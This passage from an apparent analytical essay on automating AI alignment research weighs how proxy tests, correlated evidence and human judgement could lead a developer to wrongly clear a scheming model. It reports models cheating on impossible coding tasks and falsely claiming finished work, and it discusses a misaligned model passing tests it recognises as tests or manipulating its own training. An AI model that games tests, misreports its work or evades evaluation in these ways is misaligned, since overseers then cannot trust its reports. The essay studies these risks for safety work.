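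These figures don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because the test used only moments when a person had chosen badly. Suppose the model and the person each choose badly 20% of the time, independently. At moments picked for the person's mistakes, the model would choose well 80% of the time, although it is no better overall. A fair comparison would use moments picked at random. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, because both models were tested on the same moments, though each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

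### What agreement between experts can establish

Almost all of these tests depend on somebody's opinion of what good research is, and experts often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. Reviewers seem to agree even less about proposals. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes a Stanford study in which reviewers of machine-learning proposals were consistent with one another 56% of the time, compared with 66% for NeurIPS reviewers of finished papers and 50% for chance.

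Low agreement can conceal some real knowledge. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two researchers each identify it with probability a, making independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = a² + (1 − a)²

| Agreement | Chance that each researcher is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |

At 53% agreement, each researcher would be right 62% of the time, and the majority view of 25 such researchers would be right about 90% of the time. But 53% is within the margin of error of 50%, the rate expected if they were all guessing, so the initial scores in TASTE can't show whether the researchers did any better than that.

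Label errors also affect a model's score. If 87% of the labels in TASTE are right, a perfect judge would match only 87% of them. A model that matches 60% would be right about 64% of the time, assuming its errors are independent of the label errors.

The reasons for disagreement are more informative than the rate. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 classify 129 disagreements by main cause. This classification is rough, but it separates problems that more time might solve from those it wouldn't.

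| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Misreading, confusing text, unknown earlier work or an ambiguous question | 37% |
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights for importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

Researchers could probably resolve much of the first group if they had more than ten minutes per proposal. The second group consists of differences in priors and likelihoods, which a small pilot experiment could narrow.

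More evidence might not resolve the third group of disagreements, because these researchers want different things from a study. Suppose two of them agree that a study of a monitoring system has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. One values fixing the flaw at 50 units and the other at 5, so the study's expected value is 5 units to the first and 0.5 to the second. If an alternative study is worth 2 units to both, the first will prefer the monitoring study and the second will prefer the alternative. Neither is making a mistake, so someone has to decide whose priorities count before either ranking can be called right.

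The low agreement in TASTE is therefore weak evidence that the value of a safety study is unknowable. Much of the disagreement has ordinary causes, and some comes from combining several judgements into one score. Future raters could instead estimate separately how likely each result is, which decision it would change and how much that change would matter. Their answers would show where they disagree, and researchers could later check the predicted results of any study that somebody runs.

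A model that reliably predicts what experienced researchers prefer could save them time by giving early feedback on proposals. That would be useful even if some of their preferences were mistaken, but the model would copy those mistakes. The ten raters came from two organisations that train and support safety researchers, so they may share assumptions that other experts would question. If so, their errors aren't independent, and the table above overstates how often they are right.

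A funder could test the experts' judgement by running a few proposals chosen at random, including some that the raters scored poorly, and recording which decisions the results changed. With 20 or 30 studies a year, it would take several years to learn much from this. Researchers would also spend time on some studies that are probably as weak as the raters thought.

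## Drawing a safety conclusion from proxy measurements

After a team runs its studies, someone has to decide what the results imply about whether a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this step could go catastrophically wrong even if no research agent tries to sabotage the work. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to study and align the next. People and agents combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model.

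The argument has four premises.

1. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they measure proxies and judge how much these reveal about it.
2. Different studies can be wrong for the same reason, so together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.
3. Human judgement is systematically flawed on both matters, so training agents to win human approval won't make their assessments correct.
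4. A developer who deploys a model because of a wrong assessment may have no chance to correct it.

If all four are true, a developer could deploy a dangerous model on the strength of research that had passed careful review.

### Learning about a proxy

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can score it on a virtual trading account and then on a real one, raising the risk gradually. Equally direct feedback on a superhuman system's alignment could be catastrophic. Safer tests are less direct, so their results may not carry over, just as a drug test on cells in a dish harms nobody but may not predict how the drug affects patients.

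This premise is strongest for behaviour that would appear only once a model could do serious harm. It is weaker for behaviour such as false press statements, which a company can count in ordinary use. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions are often visible in their written reasoning.

An agent can study a proxy very efficiently and still learn little about alignment. Suppose 20% of models are misaligned, and a probe that reads a model's activations for signs of deception fires in 70% of misaligned models and 45% of aligned ones. The probe then fires in half of all models. An agent that establishes for certain whether it fires in a particular model gains 1 bit about the probe, the most that any yes-or-no question can yield. But the probability of misalignment only rises to 28% or falls to 12%, a gain of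 0.03 bits about alignment. If the agent's experiments bear on alignment only through the probe, no number of them can do better, because

I(alignment; results) ≤ I(alignment; probe)

where I is mutual information. An agent rewarded for information about the probe would have a perfect score at this point. To learn more about alignment, it would need another kind of evidence.

### Five tests with a shared flaw

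Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, they could all be wrong.

A smaller example shows how much this matters. Suppose an aligned model passes each of five tests with probability 0.9 and a misaligned one with probability 0.3. If the tests are independent, five passes favour alignment by (0.9/0.3)⁵, or 243 to 1. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets a misaligned model pass them all, such as being easy to recognise as tests. A misaligned model then passes all five with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.202.

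| | Independent tests | 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model passes all five | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Misaligned model passes all five | 0.002 | 0.202 |
| Odds in favour of alignment from five passes | 243 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Probability of misalignment, starting from 20% | 0.1% | 7.9% |

More tests of the same kind can't solve this problem. Even if aligned models never failed, passing any number of tests could favour alignment by at most 1/0.2, or 5 to 1, so the probability of misalignment could not fall below 4.8%. With the original numbers, passing a sixth test would slightly raise that probability, from 7.9% to 8.6%, because an aligned model fails one test in ten and a misaligned model that benefits from the flaw always passes.

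Looking for the shared flaw is more useful. One way is to train a model to be misaligned on purpose and see whether it passes all five tests. If the tests have no shared flaw, it would pass all five only about once in 400 attempts. If they do have one, the model might still fail, because it may not exploit the flaw as a naturally misaligned model would. For the imperfect check in the table below, it is assumed to pass half the time when the flaw is present. Releasing the original model is again worth +1 if it is aligned and −9 if it isn't, so the company releases it if the probability of misalignment is below 10%.

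| Next experiment, after five passes | Bits about alignment | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A sixth similar test | 0.009 | 0 |
| An imperfect check for the flaw | 0.049 | 0.26 |
| A perfect check for the flaw | 0.159 | 0.52 |

The sixth test has no value because the company would release the model whatever the result. A perfect check would find the flaw 26% of the time. In that case, the probability of misalignment would rise to 30%, and the company would hold the model back. If the check found no flaw, the probability would fall to 0.1%.

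An investigator can therefore calculate the value of information from validating a proxy as for any other experiment, but only if the calculation includes the possible flaw. An investigator who treated the tests as independent would value even a perfect test of alignment at only 0.01 after the five passes, and would probably stop there. A greedy agent might also start in the wrong place, as in the two-bit example, because learning whether the tests are flawed provides no information about this model's alignment until the model has taken them.

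Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a similar way to choose which doubts to investigate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They suggest ranking doubts by how much each could reduce confidence or undermine the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve. This is close to ranking by value of information per hour of work, though a doubt can rank highly even if resolving it would not affect the decision to deploy.

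Barrett and colleagues also calculate that if a conclusion requires seven independent claims to be true, developers need 99.3% confidence in each claim to have 95% confidence in the conclusion. With 95% confidence in each claim, the conclusion has a probability of 70% if the claims are independent, but 95% if they are always true or false together. Ignoring correlation can therefore lead developers to underestimate the probability of a conclusion that requires every claim to be true, whereas it can lead them to overestimate how strongly several studies support the same claim.

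### How much evidence overlaps in practice

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among language models that judge which of two responses is better. They converted the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main group of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point about voting agents. If their errors stay positively correlated, the variance of the average vote doesn't shrink to zero, however many agents vote.

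Models' errors don't necessarily become more independent as the models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91–93% of one set of comparisons correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

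These results support the premise that AI-generated evidence overlaps, but they concern short answers to test questions, and safety studies can use very different methods. Neither study compared the models with a group of people, so the results can't show that agents' research would overlap more than human research does.

A low average correlation also gives only limited reassurance. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. The correlation can also change suddenly. One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' summary compared this with the pricing of mortgage-related investments before 2008, when analysts used models with correlations estimated from a period in which house prices had only risen. Bowkis and colleagues' own example is that if a new model learned to manipulate its own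 training, every alignment study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at the same time.

### How well people and models combine evidence

Bowkis and colleagues support their claim about human judgement with the example of the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic. He thinks much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The history of the aether also fits his view, because physicists abandoned the idea after better experiments and a better theory. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether alignment researchers will get the same chance to correct themselves.

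*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) gives more direct evidence that people count overlapping evidence twice. Participants estimated a number from several reports. One group saw independent reports, while another saw some reports that had already been averaged with a number they also saw separately. On a scale where 0 means handling the overlap correctly and 1 means ignoring it, the median was 0.68 in the second group, compared with 0.05 in the first. Tripling the payment barely helped, but the median fell to 0 in a simpler version of the task. Most participants could do the necessary calculations, and drawing their attention to the overlap greatly improved their estimates.

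Some AI models account for overlap between pieces of evidence very well when someone describes it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources and stated how strongly the reports from each source depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three identical copies from one source the weight of 2.9 independent reports. An instruction to count each source only once helped Haiku in that case, but it made Opus and Sol less accurate when reports from the same source were independent.

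Models can also recognise that sources overlap but fail to account for this when weighing the evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three medical claims. The model always identified which of two papers came from a new clinical trial, but when it had to combine the evidence, it always counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation. On two further claims, telling it to group the papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. Weaker models may ignore such help. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two locally run models ignored a note that several news reports were reprints of one story, while Gemini 2.5 Pro took it into account.

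The calculation is therefore probably not the main obstacle for the best models. In all these experiments, the researchers knew which reports overlapped, but nobody can list every assumption that a hundred alignment studies share, just as nobody can list every explanation for a false answer.

### What automation could make worse

Human research contains errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find, partly because training agents on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose 10% of studies have an error that reviewers would notice and 2% have one they would miss. If training removed every noticeable error, the agents' work would be more reliable than before, but reviewing it would no longer help. The agents' work would be less reliable than human work only if training made hidden errors much more common. This could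 happen if a flawed study with a clear result won more approval than a sound study with an ambiguous one.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat one another's mistakes. Reviewers will also have less time for each study as the number of studies grows. Eventually, solutions for very capable systems may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

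Some of this is still a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task 29% of the time. These figures show that models often misbehave on very hard tasks, but people can still catch many of these errors. Another AI model may not catch the rest. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model adopts another source's error more often if it already found that wrong answer plausible.

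One reader replied that people will know AI-generated research is unreliable and will discount it. Millions of AI-written papers might then change people's minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. On this view, weak evidence is the main problem with automation, and overconfidence is a smaller one.

The reply works if people discount the whole body of research, but not if they discount each study separately. Suppose a cautious reviewer treats each test in the earlier example as favouring alignment by only 1.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Five passes then favour alignment by 7.6 to 1 and twenty by more than 3,000 to 1, although the shared flaw keeps the true figure from ever exceeding 5 to 1. Reviewers may also mistake their own agreement with an agent for extra evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who makes this mistake and double-counts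 the information that both they and the AI system have.

### Decisions that cannot be repeated

In most research, later experiments or practical failures expose mistakes, and researchers revise their conclusions. If a company can quickly withdraw a model that turns out to be faulty, releasing it is partly an experiment. But a sufficiently capable misaligned model might do irreversible harm before anyone noticed the mistake.

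A developer should accept less risk when releasing a misaligned model would do more harm. Suppose the loss from releasing one is 99 instead of 9, so the highest acceptable probability of misalignment falls from 10% to 1%. After the model passes five tests, a developer who assumes the tests are independent would put the probability of misalignment at 0.1% and release the model, expecting a gain of 0.9. If there is a 20% chance that the tests share a flaw, the probability is 7.9% and releasing the model has an expected loss of 6.9. With a loss of 9 instead of 99, the developer would release the model under either assumption, because both probabilities are below 10%.

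A reader of Griffin's note replied that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with ever smaller gaps between releases. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a failure might show up while the model can do only limited harm, and developers could correct their assessments. This weakens the premise for failures that appear gradually, but not for a model that hides its aims until it is capable enough to act on them. Developers would also use a wrongly cleared model to help assess the next one, so its errors could carry over.

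### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to automate only the work on failures that have objective benchmarks. Chen and colleagues reduced ten such failures in small models, then tried a harder case by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the trained model reached 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the audit is itself a proxy, and the agent had been working to raise the score on it. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training, and they acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

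A reader who works on verifying physical AI systems, such as robots, suggested also measuring how many of the relevant situations the tests cover. This would replace part of an overall judgement with a measurement people can check. The reader accepted that the list of situations would never be complete and that the method wouldn't deal with correlated evidence.

Another proposal is to train agents on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design an experiment to reveal whether a new model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues object that such training is only as good as the existing tests. If a dishonest model can pass them, the agent will learn to predict that it passes. The evidence on transfer so far is also discouraging. Li and colleagues trained models on two puzzles and found almost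 no gain on a third. Training Ibis0 on two kinds of biological data barely helped it tell true hypotheses from false ones on a third kind.

Researchers could test this more directly on problems where they know the answer but the agent doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of finished research projects too recent to be in their training data and comparing how the agents continue the work with how people did. They also suggest using tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, to see whether a method helps non-experts reach the right judgement.

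Another approach is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. For example, in AI debate, two agents argue over a claim until a person has to judge only one decisive step. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still require difficult judgements, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to ordinary models. Existing methods also lack a good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another. Shao and Krishna's results suggest that models can do this well when they are given a description of the overlap or told to group the evidence, but the tests used small problems with known answers.

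Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. Another agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the condensed version, which would be scored on the accuracy of those predictions. People would have much less to review. But if all the original studies shared a false assumption, a condensed version could get a perfect score by repeating it. Researchers could test whether reviewers would notice by using another proposal from Bowkis and colleagues, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team, assisted by agents, tries to find them.
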